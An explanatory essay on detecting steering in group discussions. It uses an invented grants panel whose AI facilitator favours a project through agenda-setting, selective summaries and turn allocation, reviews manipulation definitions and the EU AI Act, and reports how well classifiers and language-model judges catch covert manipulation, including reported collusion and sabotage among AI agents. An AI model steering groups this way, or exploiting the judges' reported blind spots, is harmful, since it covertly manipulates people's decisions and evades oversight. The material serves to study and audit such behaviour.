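# Detecting steering that only shows up across a whole multi-party conversation

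## How a discussion can be steered without an objectionable message

Steering is directional influence on what a group decides or believes, whether or not anyone intended it. The participant best able to steer a group discussion is usually the facilitator, the person or AI system that proposes topics, calls on speakers and summarizes. Facilitators should not favor one side. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* describes the role as guiding the process while participants form their own opinions, and rules out supplying content or directing the outcome.

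However, facilitators who break that rule use the same tools as those who keep it. *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues, 2025) surveys these tools. Facilitators first try mild interventions, such as summarizing key points and balancing participation. They also redirect off-topic comments and guide the group from one topic to the next. Any of these can bias a decision even if the facilitator writes nothing false, rude or pushy.

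An auditor is a person or system that examines discussions to decide whether someone steered them. Steering counts as manipulation only when it also meets a stated test of intent, concealment or harm. An auditor can often establish that a discussion tilted long before anyone can determine why.

### The grants panel

In an invented case, a foundation can fund one of three health projects: A, a phone app that reminds patients to take their medicine; B, a mobile clinic; or C, a training course for community nurses. Five reviewers (Mara, Nils, Omar, Petra and Ruth) have read the applications and filed written reviews. They meet in a forty-minute text chat run by an AI facilitator. The software company that operates the facilitator may favour A, perhaps because it hopes to host the app.

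The facilitator opens by saying, "Welcome, everyone. Shall we start with A? It has a working pilot, two partner hospitals and the lowest cost per patient." All of this is true. The reviewers then raise four objections. Nils points out that the pilot covered only 40 patients. Omar finds no money in the budget for maintenance after the first year. Petra says that a third of the patients in the region have no smartphone, and Mara recalls that a similar app in the next region lost most of its users within six months.

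"Thank you, this is very helpful," the facilitator writes. "So A's team would need to address the size of the pilot and the maintenance budget. We have fourteen minutes left for B and C." The panel hurries through both. Just before the vote, the facilitator adds, "Ruth, we haven't heard much from you today. Would you like to close?" Ruth, who ranked A first in her written review, praises A. Three reviewers vote for A and two for B.

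Each of the facilitator's messages is unobjectionable on its own. They are polite and accurate, and the last one is good practice because it gave a quiet member a chance to speak. But the messages look different when read together. A had the first slot and 26 of the 40 minutes. The summary kept only the two objections that more money could fix and dropped the other two. The last person to speak before the vote was a known supporter.

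None of this proves steering, however. Some project had to go first, and A comes first in the alphabet. Ruth had in fact said the least. A may also be the best of the three, in which case the group would have chosen it in a fair meeting too. To conclude that the facilitator changed the result, an auditor needs a baseline of the discussions or outcomes to expect without the suspected steering.

### Four means of steering

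Agenda-setting is the choice of what the group discusses, in what order and for how long. In the panel, it gave A a long hearing and left B and C to share the remaining minutes. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an experiment on group decisions with a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) as facilitator, found that the facilitator mainly influenced what information entered the discussion and did not shape how the group then processed it. That influence is limited, but it would be enough in a panel where a single missing fact decides the vote. The model's messages were also much longer than those of human facilitators and kept arriving throughout a ten-minute discussion, so they may have crowded participants' messages out of the chat window. *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups* (2026) describes another risk, which comes from tools that divide a meeting into phases.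 If people treat the structure as authoritative, they may settle on an interpretation too early.

Selective summarizing means choosing which contributions to keep in the recap. The reviewers who raised the smartphone problem and the failed app could have objected to the summary, but people in a fast meeting often don't, and the group then works from the shorter list. Every summary leaves something out. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* makes this point about governments that use AI to digest public comments, arguing that every act of compression determines what becomes visible and what disappears. A single omission is therefore weak evidence of steering, but omissions that repeatedly favor the same position deserve a closer look.

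Turn allocation is the choice of who speaks, when and how often. An AI facilitator can control it almost completely. *Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, 2026) presents a classroom system for mixed groups of students and agents, which are language models that act as participants, each with a role, a memory and the ability to send messages. Most stages of the discussion begin with 90 seconds in which anybody may contribute. After that, the system gives the floor to one participant at a time, and when somebody asks a question, it chooses who answers. Nothing suggests that the system favours anyone, but a version that did could choose who answers the hardest question about a proposal by sending messages that contain little more than names.

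The fourth means is selecting and ordering true statements, which any participant can do, not just the facilitator. A summary draws on what others have said, but here the speaker can use any fact. The opening message about A listed a pilot, two hospitals and a low cost. An equally accurate opening could have mentioned 40 patients, no maintenance money and a third of the region without smartphones. A fact-checker would approve both, but they would give a reviewer who had skimmed the application opposite first impressions.

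### Why a filter on single messages misses it

Much automated checking of online discussion is content moderation, which Korre and colleagues describe as flagging or removing unwanted content. This kind of filter classifies a message by whether it is abusive, false or threatening. The facilitator's summary of the objections to A is none of these, so the filter should pass it. A more accurate filter would pass it with greater confidence, because the evidence of steering lies outside the message.

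The facilitator steered the discussion partly by leaving two objections out of the summary. The omission is visible only to someone who has read Petra's and Mara's messages. The order of invitations also steered the discussion, because the facilitator invited Ruth last and her written review, which is not in the chat, had already ranked A first. An auditor with the whole transcript and the panel's papers can detect both.

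An auditor has to compare several meetings to detect repeated favouritism. Suppose that a facilitator serves many three-project panels and that its operator has a favourite in each. If the facilitator picked the opening project at random, the favourite would go first in one meeting out of three, so one such opening is very weak evidence of steering. Six in a row would happen by chance about once in 729 tries, but even that pattern wouldn't reveal its cause. Perhaps the facilitator goes alphabetically and the favourites have names early in the alphabet, or perhaps it starts with the first application received and the operator's partners apply early. An auditor has to rule out such innocent explanations, and most of them can't be seen in the text of any message.

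### Where AI systems hold these roles

The most familiar example is the meeting notetaker, software that records, transcribes and summarizes a conversation. According to ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026), such a tool can give all participants a recap of key points and a to-do list seconds after an hour-long video conference. A notetaker can influence people who later rely on its recap because they were absent or have forgotten what was said, even though it doesn't choose speakers or set the agenda during the meeting. A participant who knows what the tool tends to pick up may also word remarks to suit it.

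Deliberation platforms, which host structured discussions among citizens, give AI more of the facilitator's job. The OECD report draws on 50 cases from 22 countries. In one, 514 Chileans spent three days in 2021 discussing pensions and healthcare online, while an AI facilitator named Alice divided the speaking time and encouraged everyone to take part. In another, the English city of Cambridge used an AI tool in 2024 to analyse residents' comments on design rules for its northern neighbourhoods and generate a report. The council's consultation team estimated that the tool halved the time the analysis took. An auditor would ask for different records in each case, because Alice allocated speaking turns while the Cambridge tool summarized comments.

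In groups of agents, the corresponding role is the orchestrator. *InconLens* (2026) describes it as a central agent that breaks a request into intermediate goals, assigns subtasks to workers, monitors progress and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop; designs built around one are among the most widely used. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports an Anthropic experiment with one lead agent and 999 helpers. The lead was instructed to split the problem into parts and assign them, and in 28.7 hours the team wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Because a computer could check the proof, a lead with odd preferences could have wasted effort but could not have made a bad proof pass. There is no such test for a grants panel's decisions or for most questions put to committees.

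An orchestrator can have this kind of control without contributing anything of substance. In *ODSA* (2026), a method for solving problems with many calls to one model, the orchestrator never attempts the problem. It assigns actions to workers, which see only the problem and their assigned action, and it ends the investigation by accepting one of their solutions. An auditor would find no answer proposed by the orchestrator in its messages, although it decided what every worker saw and which answer to accept.

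### Three cases an auditor may face

In the simplest case, only one facilitator is steering, because the software company has told it to help A or has trained it in a way that produces the same behaviour. All the evidence is then in what one participant says, which makes the search manageable. The facilitator's bias should also change with the company's interests. If the company favours a nurse-training scheme in next month's panel, the facilitator should start favouring nurses.

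Several participants may also steer a discussion together. For example, the facilitator might be fair, but Mara, Omar and Ruth might have secretly agreed beforehand to support A. One praises the hospitals, another calls the budget gap routine, and the third asks for an early vote. None of them pushes hard, so each looks like an ordinary reviewer to an auditor who examines them separately. Any evidence is in how their contributions fit together, and the auditor must distinguish a secret agreement from three people honestly liking the same project. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that AI agents can collude too, and describes collusion, sabotage and coordination failures in experiments on groups of its Claude models.

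Finally, a facilitator instructed to be neutral can still have a bias that nobody intended. In a charity-allocation experiment by Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), reported in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, facilitators shifted money between causes, apparently by restating participants' outlying proposals. Anthropic raises a similar worry about larger systems, where quirks that are harmless in one agent might compound into outcomes that nobody wants. Searching for a motive would not reveal this kind of bias. Complaints from the group would not be a dependable warning either, because people widely prefer AI facilitation even though it rarely improves consensus and can quietly steer outcomes, as *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) notes in summing up recent studies of live deliberation.

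The auditor seldom knows at the start which case applies, and the remedies differ. Replacing the facilitator would address a hidden goal or an unintended bias, though a new facilitator built on the same model might well have the same bias. It would not help if three reviewers had an agreement.

### What a flag is worth

Any method for finding steering will sometimes flag an innocent meeting. The false positive rate, which is the share of innocent cases a detector flags, means little without the share of guilty cases it catches, since a detector that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) reports both for a related problem, cyberattacks split across many conversations. At the same catch rate of 85%, a monitor with memory across conversations wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones, compared with 9.0% for a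 monitor without it.

Prevalence is the share of all examined cases that were steered, and precision is the share of flagged cases that were steered. People often confuse precision with the false positive rate, which can be a serious mistake. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 panels, of which 20 were steered, a prevalence of 2%. The detector catches 16 of the 20 and has a false positive rate of 5%, so it also flags 49 of the 980 panels that were not steered. Only 16 of the 65 flags are correct, so precision is about 25% and about three out of four accusations would be false.

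If someone had steered 200 of the 1,000 panels, the same detector would catch 160 of them and wrongly flag 40 of the other 800, raising its precision to 80%. To reach 80% precision at the original prevalence of 2%, it could wrongly flag at most four of the 980 unsteered panels, a false positive rate of about 0.4%.

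## Measuring whether the outcome shifted, and when a shift is manipulation

The panel voted three to two for A, and nobody observed how it would have voted without the facilitator's influence. An auditor can estimate that from three main baselines: similar panels with no facilitator, similar panels with a different facilitator, and the reviewers' own views before the meeting. These can produce different estimates, so the auditor should choose a baseline before seeing any results, to avoid picking the one that makes the shift look largest.

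### Choosing a baseline

Comparing the panel with unfacilitated ones measures the whole effect of having this facilitator, including things any facilitator would do, such as taking up time and filling the chat. A difference alone therefore doesn't show favouritism. Unfacilitated panels can also be biased. Groups left alone tend to discuss what everybody already knows, so if each weakness of A was known to only one reviewer, the panel might overrate A even without a facilitator.

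"No facilitator" can also mean several things. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) raise this problem for systems that recommend content, where the alternative could be a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's or none at all. For the grants panel, the alternative could be a meeting chaired by a foundation employee or one that nobody chairs.

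For a foundation that will use some facilitator anyway, a different facilitator is the better baseline, because the effects common to all facilitators cancel out. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* shows how to set up such a comparison. Its 281 groups of five worked with an AI facilitator, a human facilitator, no facilitator, or only a one-time message encouraging everyone to share what they knew. The human and the AI received the same core instructions. The message condition is easy to add and shows how much a group changes just from being reminded to share. However, a difference between two facilitators doesn't show which of them is biased. If there is no difference, both may be biased in the same direction, especially if they run on the same model.

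The reviewers' earlier views are the easiest baseline to obtain, because the panel has already filed written reviews. If only Ruth ranked A first in those reviews, then at least two reviewers moved to A during the meeting. But people hold meetings partly to change their minds. Carroll and Chan's group criticize using a person's initial state as a baseline because people change without being manipulated, and many of the changes are good. Comparing the outcome with earlier views also can't separate the facilitator's influence from that of Nils or Petra.

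The strongest design combines earlier views with one of the other baselines. Suppose that in panels run by the suspected facilitator, 30% of reviewers rank the operator's favourite first beforehand and 44% vote for it afterwards. In comparable panels with another facilitator, the figures are 31% and 36%. The favourite gains 14 points with the suspected facilitator and 5 with the other, so the estimated shift is 9 points. This works best if the foundation assigns facilitators at random. If it mostly uses the suspected one for technology grants, the panels may differ in ways that have nothing to do with steering. Even with random assignment, the auditor needs enough panels to distinguish a 9-point shift from chance.

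### The charity study

Parisi and colleagues at Google DeepMind directly measured how AI facilitators change what groups decide. In their experiment, 879 people in groups of three decided how to divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. Each group held three rounds, each covering three of the charities. In each round, members privately proposed a split, chatted for five minutes, and then privately proposed a split again. Groups that ended in closer agreement had more influence on the final payout, which gave members a reason to compromise.

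One study, with 204 people, compared three models as facilitators (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini), all with the same short prompt. The other, with 675 people, used only Gemini and compared two styles of facilitation against having no facilitator. The researchers told the summarizing facilitator to recap the members' positions without suggesting allocations, and the principles-based facilitator to speak only when it detected one of six problems, such as uneven participation or hasty agreement. Every group went through all three conditions in random order. The table gives the results of the larger study.

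| | No facilitator | Summarizing | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in consensus during discussion (0–100 scale) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Share given to Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | 3.8 points lower | 5.5 points lower |
| Messages from participants per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality of turns (variance within a group) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
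| "I felt heard and understood" (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The differences in consensus were not statistically significant. The median group without a facilitator already finished with a perfect score, which left little room for improvement. Yet one charity lost several points under both facilitators. A consensus score doesn't capture this, because three people who all give a charity 10% get the same score as three who all give it 40%. An auditor should record how much support each option received and from whom, as well as whether the group agreed.

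Satisfaction would have been an equally poor guide. Many participants who preferred having a facilitator wrote in free-text comments that it made the discussion more inclusive. But ratings for feeling heard did not rise, and turns were no more equal than before.

The suspected mechanism is that restating an unusual proposal can make it more prominent and perhaps more respectable. One transcript shows how this can happen. A participant proposed giving 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to an orphans' charity. Another had chosen 50%, 50% and 0% but offered to change. The facilitator repeated both splits, and the first participant said that 50–50 would be fine too. The facilitator then proposed 50%, 50% and 0%, and asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a small share for the orphans. All three accepted within about half a minute.

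This mechanism explains why allocations might move, but not the direction. Restating outliers lowers a charity's average only if the facilitator repeats low proposals more often than high ones, or if the low ones are more persuasive. Both facilitators in the larger study ran on the same model, so a bias in that model could have contributed.

### How far to trust the steering result

Parisi's team planned the size of the study around consensus and describe the steering analysis as exploratory. They report p-values below 0.001 for the drop in the women's fund. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. They calculated theirs with Welch's t-test, which compares two averages and treats the observations as independent. But the answers of three people who have just agreed on a split are not independent, and are closer to one observation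 counted three times.

The paper mentions no adjustment for people sharing a group. If the test used individual allocations and the members of each group gave identical answers, the test statistic should be divided by about 1.7, the square root of three. A result at p = 0.001 would then weaken to about p = 0.06. The paper also mentions no correction for testing nine charities under two facilitators. Eighteen tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false alarm on average, even if neither facilitator had any effect.

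Two further choices make the evidence weaker than the design allowed. The researchers compared post-discussion allocations without subtracting each member's earlier allocation, which they had also recorded. They report that Gemini, in the study of three models, raised an animal-welfare charity's share compared with all-human groups, but that study had no all-human groups, so the baseline presumably came from the other study's participants. The charity results are a good reason to check facilitators for steering, but they don't establish how large the effect usually is.

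### A shift can be an improvement

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hiring decision with a correct answer. Each of three candidates had ten ratings, and the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. For each candidate, every member saw four ratings that the whole group saw and two that no one else did. The members' information sheets pointed to different candidates, so a group could identify the best one only by combining the sheets.

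An AI facilitator summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. The correct decision was made by 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) without the facilitator and 26 of 46 (56.5%) with it. The rate with the facilitator was the same whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

The facilitator had not seen the ratings and didn't know who the best candidate was, so it could not have favoured that person. It still shifted outcomes by 24 points, using some of the same tools as the facilitator in the grants panel. A shift alone is therefore not evidence of wrongdoing.

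The improvement may be smaller than it looks. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and facilitation also made unanimous votes more likely, so some of the gain may have come from a dissenter joining two people who were already right. *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, which used larger groups and a different task, found no significant effect on decisions from either human or AI facilitators.

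Unlike the hiring task, the grants panel has no known correct answer. The auditor can still check whether the facilitator brought out more of what the reviewers knew. In the hiring experiment, groups with a shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without one. The grants facilitator instead held back some of what the reviewers knew when it dropped two objections from its summary. The auditor can also check whether shifts across many panels favor the operator's interests, which would not be expected from a facilitator that only helps groups use their information.

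### What private chats imply for groups

Auditors can't easily judge how large a shift to expect from covert influence, because the best field evidence comes from one-on-one conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The rest used an ordinary version, and some of them then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

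The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers calculated that in a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. They added this calculation after the fact, and the 1-point figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

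The effect was small partly because the covert chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the message. But Velez and colleagues estimate that covert persuasion moved the people it did reach by 0.068 standard deviations, still far less than the open conversation, so lack of opportunity can't be the whole explanation. A brief aside in a chat about something else is probably also a weak argument.

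A facilitator has plenty of these opportunities, because the grants panel meets to discuss A, B and C, and every reviewer sees every message. In a smaller experiment from the same project, which is closer to this situation, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. The chatbot was told either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced account. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week treatment, and some of the effect remained three weeks later.

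Even so, we can't predict from any of these figures what would happen in a group. In a private chat, nobody else can object to a slanted argument or lend it support by repeating it. The chatbot also could not decide who spoke or whose remarks to include in a summary. The study is good evidence that covert asides are weak, but it did not test most of the ways a facilitator can steer a conversation.

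Voting can also turn small changes in individuals into larger changes in the result. Suppose each of five reviewers independently has an even chance of voting for A over B. If the facilitator raises each reviewer's chance by one percentage point, A's chance of winning a majority rises by about two points. Raising each reviewer's chance by 21 points would take A's chance from 50% to about 85%. Real reviewers influence one another, so the numbers would differ, but an auditor shouldn't dismiss a small effect on individuals when the vote is likely to be close.

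### Tests of manipulation

Once an auditor has found a shift, they need a further test to determine whether it counts as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues organize the competing definitions of manipulation around incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Several of the definitions they review also involve bypassing a person's reasoning. Different definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same meeting, so the auditor should state which one they are using.

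**Incentive.** An AI system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. The software company's hope of hosting the app is a commercial interest, which doesn't by itself give the facilitator such an incentive. To find one, the auditor would need to know how the company trained the facilitator. Rewarding high satisfaction ratings would have given it an incentive to please reviewers, and rewarding grants to the company's partners would have given it an incentive to help A. But a system may never act on an incentive, and a plain instruction from the company could produce favouritism without one, so an incentive is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of manipulation.

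**Intent.** Carroll's group say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This does not imply that the system is conscious. One sign of intent is that the system adapts to preserve its influence when circumstances change. An auditor could test for this by replaying the discussion with one element changed, such as making Omar A's supporter instead of Ruth, and checking whom the facilitator invites to speak last. Intent becomes more plausible if the last invitation follows the supporter, but there is an innocent explanation if it always goes to the quietest person. There is no agreed way to measure intent, and an auditor who requires proof of it will have to clear a facilitator whose bias nobody planned.

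**Concealment.** Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation more narrowly, as covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from that user. The reviewers know that an AI runs their meeting, and they can read everything it writes. If the company told the AI to help A and the reviewers don't know this, its objective is hidden and the narrower definition applies. The definition doesn't cover an unintended bias, which has no objective to hide, although the reviewers would be just as unaware of it.

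Asking the reviewers whether they noticed anything would not be conclusive, because they may be mistaken and the question itself may make them suspicious. In the basic-income experiment, the covert treatment raised users' ratings of the chatbot as "trying to persuade" by only 0.13 standard deviations. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

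One definition of **harm** that Carroll and Chan's group discuss is that an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. This raises the baseline problem again. Patients were harmed if the panel would otherwise have funded the mobile clinic and the clinic would have helped them more. The clinic's applicants also lost a grant they might have won. If A was the best project, the outcome may have harmed nobody the foundation meant to help. A test based only on outcomes would therefore excuse a facilitator that secretly rigged the vote in favour of the best project. Some people would count the reviewers' loss of control over their own decision as a harm, but then almost any hidden influence is harmful, and testing for harm adds little to testing for concealment.

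On a strict reading, nothing bypassed the reviewers' reasoning, because they weighed evidence and raised objections throughout the meeting. A broader reading also counts interference with reasoning, and the facilitator interfered by removing two objections from the list the reviewers were working from. True statements can interfere with reasoning too, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of telling someone about real plane crashes to keep them from boarding a flight. However, the broader reading could apply to any incomplete summary.

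For the panel, the most practical test is whether there was a hidden objective. The auditor could find out by reading the company's instructions to the facilitator and its contracts with A's team, whereas intent has no accepted measure and harm depends on how three health projects would have turned out. If neither the instructions nor the contracts show a hidden objective, the auditor can still report steering and recommend a different facilitator.

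### The EU rule

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act combines several of these tests in a ban on AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the conditions for the ban to apply, following the European Commission's guidelines. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group, which means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The changed behaviour must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm.

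Under the guidelines, the ban can apply even when the provider did not intend to manipulate anyone, despite the word "purposefully", but there is an exception for incidental effects if the provider took appropriate preventive measures. The guidelines are not binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively. About a year after the ban took effect in February 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action.

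The panel's facilitator is an AI system in use, and a lawyer could argue that its selective summary was a deceptive technique. Proving material distortion would be harder, because the lawyer would need to show that the summary substantially impaired the reviewers' ability to decide and that they would otherwise have chosen differently, which again requires a baseline.

The requirement of significant harm is probably the largest obstacle to applying this ban. Harm to people outside the meeting counts, including harm to patients, but funding a decent app instead of a somewhat better clinic seems unlikely to qualify. The case would be stronger if the decision left patients without urgent care. Much steering may therefore fall outside the ban, so a foundation that wants a neutral facilitator should require neutrality in its contract with the software company.

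## Screening transcripts with classifiers and language-model judges

The easiest way to look for steering is to give a transcript to a model and ask whether anyone in it manipulates anyone else. The model can be a classifier, which learns from labelled examples how to sort texts, or a language-model judge, which is prompted to label them. Either can process the grants panel's chat in seconds, without a baseline or any help from the software company. But a classifier finds only what resembles its examples, a judge's labels depend on its prompt, and researchers have mostly studied manipulation that shows in the wording.

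### From film scripts to group talk

In *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) labelled 4,000 movie dialogues with the manipulators' techniques and the vulnerabilities they targeted. Language models did poorly on these dialogues, and extra training on existing data about toxic language and mental health did not fix the problem, which suggests that recognizing manipulation takes more than recognizing abuse.

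Those dialogues are scripted and involve two people. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) instead uses MultiManip, a set of 220 group dialogues from *Survivor*, a reality show whose contestants vote one another out. About half are manipulative. Five students read each dialogue and answered whether it contained mental manipulation and, if so, which of 11 techniques. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.429, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. On an evenly split yes-or-no question with that kappa, two students would agree about 71% of the time.

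SELF-PERCEPT prompts a judge model in two steps. The model first lists what each person says and does, including mismatches between words and actions. It then uses the list to infer the speakers' attitudes and decide whether anyone is manipulating others, and how. With this method, GPT-4o identified techniques with 42% accuracy, compared with 27% for a plain question and 39% for a prompt with a few worked examples. The gap between 42% and 39% is about seven dialogues. The paper also reports an F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of true cases found). GPT-4o's F1 is 0.37, but its precision is 0.31 and its recall 0.20, and F1 can't exceed both if all three are averaged in the same way. The ranking of prompts is therefore shaky, though all the scores are low.

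An auditor also needs to know who is responsible. In *CLAIM*, Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,063 courtroom conversations for whether manipulation was present, who the main manipulator was and which techniques were used. The conversations come from the US Supreme Court, other courts and television court shows, and most are about 1,000 words long. On a sample of 100, annotators agreed less as the questions became more specific, with agreement of 0.68 on presence, 0.59 on the manipulator and 0.41 on technique. The researchers tried to keep only conversations on which most annotators agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

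Their detector first infers what each speaker is trying to achieve. It then uses four specialized copies of a small language model, one to detect manipulation, one to name the manipulator and techniques, one to collect evidence and one to combine the results. In 73% of test conversations, it correctly judged whether manipulation was present. It correctly identified the manipulator in 61% and the techniques in 26%.

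The published rates fit a test set of 156 conversations, of which 95 were manipulative. A detector that always answered "yes" would have scored 61% on that set, only 12 points below CLAIM's 73% accuracy. On those counts, CLAIM caught 78 of the 95 manipulative conversations but also flagged 25 of the 61 non-manipulative ones, a false positive rate of 41%.

Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) simulated a much larger collection for *CogManip*. Thirteen language models each played an assistant in 1,000 scenarios, such as consumer advice and life planning, while another model played the user. This produced 13,000 four-turn conversations. The prompt gave the assistant a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. GPT-4o then scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 strategies, including false urgency and emotional blackmail.

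This judge could read the assistant's private reasoning, which an outside auditor usually can't. The researchers also pushed it towards suspicion by telling it that one extra sympathetic sentence could count as manipulation and that it should not give zeros lightly. Human annotators scored 1,680 of the conversations, two people to each. After adjusting for harsh and lenient scorers, the researchers found a correlation of 0.459 between the judge's scores and the human ones. Yue and colleagues take this as strong support for the judge, but one set of scores accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

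When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores rose on "strategic sandbagging", which means hiding an aim behind a neutral manner. They suggest that the model was only wording things more cautiously. If so, the judge was partly scoring neutrality as concealment, and it might wrongly flag a fair facilitator for the same reason.

### What the labels leave out

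None of these datasets labels steering through the agenda, summaries or speaking turns. CogManip comes closest, since its consumer scenarios are meant to test whether an assistant guides a purchase by presenting information selectively. But none of its 15 strategies is defined as selective use of true information, and its conversations have only two parties, so there is no third person for the assistant to call on or pass over.

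The courtroom and *Survivor* conversations may well contain unlabeled steering of this kind, since judges control who speaks in court and contestants choose whom to include in a conversation. But the MultiManip annotators saw only dialogues that a language model had flagged as possible examples based on specific conversational patterns, so they probably never saw steering that showed none of those patterns.

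Collecting more natural speech solves only part of the problem. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) introduces 5,000 dialogues from web videos, including group discussions, with the hesitations and interruptions that film scripts lack. It defines mental manipulation as using language to influence or control a person's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. Giving Ruth the last word fits that definition only loosely. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) criticizes earlier work for using simulated or debate-style settings rather than the everyday conversations where covert manipulation is most likely.

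We can therefore infer little about the grants panel from a good score on these datasets. An annotator using any of these label sets could also reasonably have marked the restated proposals in the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues as innocent.

### Judges told what to look for, and judges not told

An auditor rarely knows in advance what form the manipulation will take. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, measured how much this matters. They defined ten categories of what they call hidden intentions in the answers of AI systems:

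- vagueness that avoids commitment
- false authority
- refusing legitimate questions as unsafe
- invented consensus ("most people think...")
- insecure computer code
- covert promotion of products
- political slant
- flattery and agreement that reinforce a user's beliefs
- emotional pressure
- disinformation and bias

To get examples with known labels, they set up two small language models to show each behaviour on a chosen topic and answer normally otherwise. One version promoted Mercedes whenever somebody asked about cars. The models produced 4,000 answers, 400 per category, about half of them manipulative. Three annotators checked a tenth of the answers, and their majority label matched the intended one for 87.5% to 100% of them, depending on the category.

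The researchers first tried classifiers, which mostly learned to recognize the topic. For example, they trained one on refusals to discuss pizza and tested it on refusals to discuss plants. For several categories, F1 fell below 0.15 on the new topic. The classifiers also flagged harmless answers that resembled manipulative ones. A classifier trained on past grants panels might likewise learn to flag mentions of phone apps.

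They then tested language-model judges with two kinds of prompt, one describing the category to look for and the other asking about manipulation in general. The table shows average error rates for six of the eleven judges.

| Judge | Told: innocent answers flagged | Told: manipulation missed | Not told: innocent answers flagged | Not told: manipulation missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 12% | 19% | 20% |
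| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 18% | 10% | 27% |
| o3 | 10% | 22% | 3% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 7% | 66% | 2% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 8% | 15% | 4% | 40% |
| Gemma3-12B | 44% | 3% | 90% | 1% |

Without a description, o3 missed more than half of the manipulation, while Claude Opus 4 flagged two-thirds of the innocent answers. The two models seem to differ mainly in their threshold for calling something manipulative, which a general question doesn't set. Models built to reason at length had no consistent advantage. Srivastav and colleagues read the reasoning of one such judge, Qwen QwQ-32B, and found that it often gave innocent explanations for manipulative answers.

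GPT-5.4 is the only judge in the study released after 2025. It flagged about half as many innocent answers as GPT-4.1 when not told what to look for, but it missed more of the manipulation, so it is not clearly better. Later models may improve on both.

Results differ widely between categories, which the averages don't show. Covert promotion of products is the category closest to a facilitator that favours A, and the judges missed more of it when given a description. GPT-4.1 missed 32% of the promotion when told to look for it and 3.5% when asked about manipulation in general, though with the general question it also flagged 32% of the innocent answers. The description may have made it require clearer evidence. For vagueness, a description made the judges miss less. Without one, GPT-4.1 missed 96% of it and GPT-5.4 more than 99%, presumably because a vague answer contains nothing that looks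 wrong. This suggests that a facilitator whose every message looks harmless would also be hard to detect.

The test conditions were also favourable, because each item was a single answer that openly expressed one behaviour. A facilitator's steering may be spread over forty minutes. The researchers expect detection to be harder in real use.

### Precision when steering is rare

Half of the answers in that study were manipulative, but an auditor should expect steering to be much rarer than that. Precision depends on the prevalence π, the true positive rate TPR (the share of steered cases that the detector catches) and the false positive rate FPR. Out of all the cases examined, a share TPR × π are steered and flagged, and a share FPR × (1 − π) are innocent and flagged. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives:

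precision = (TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

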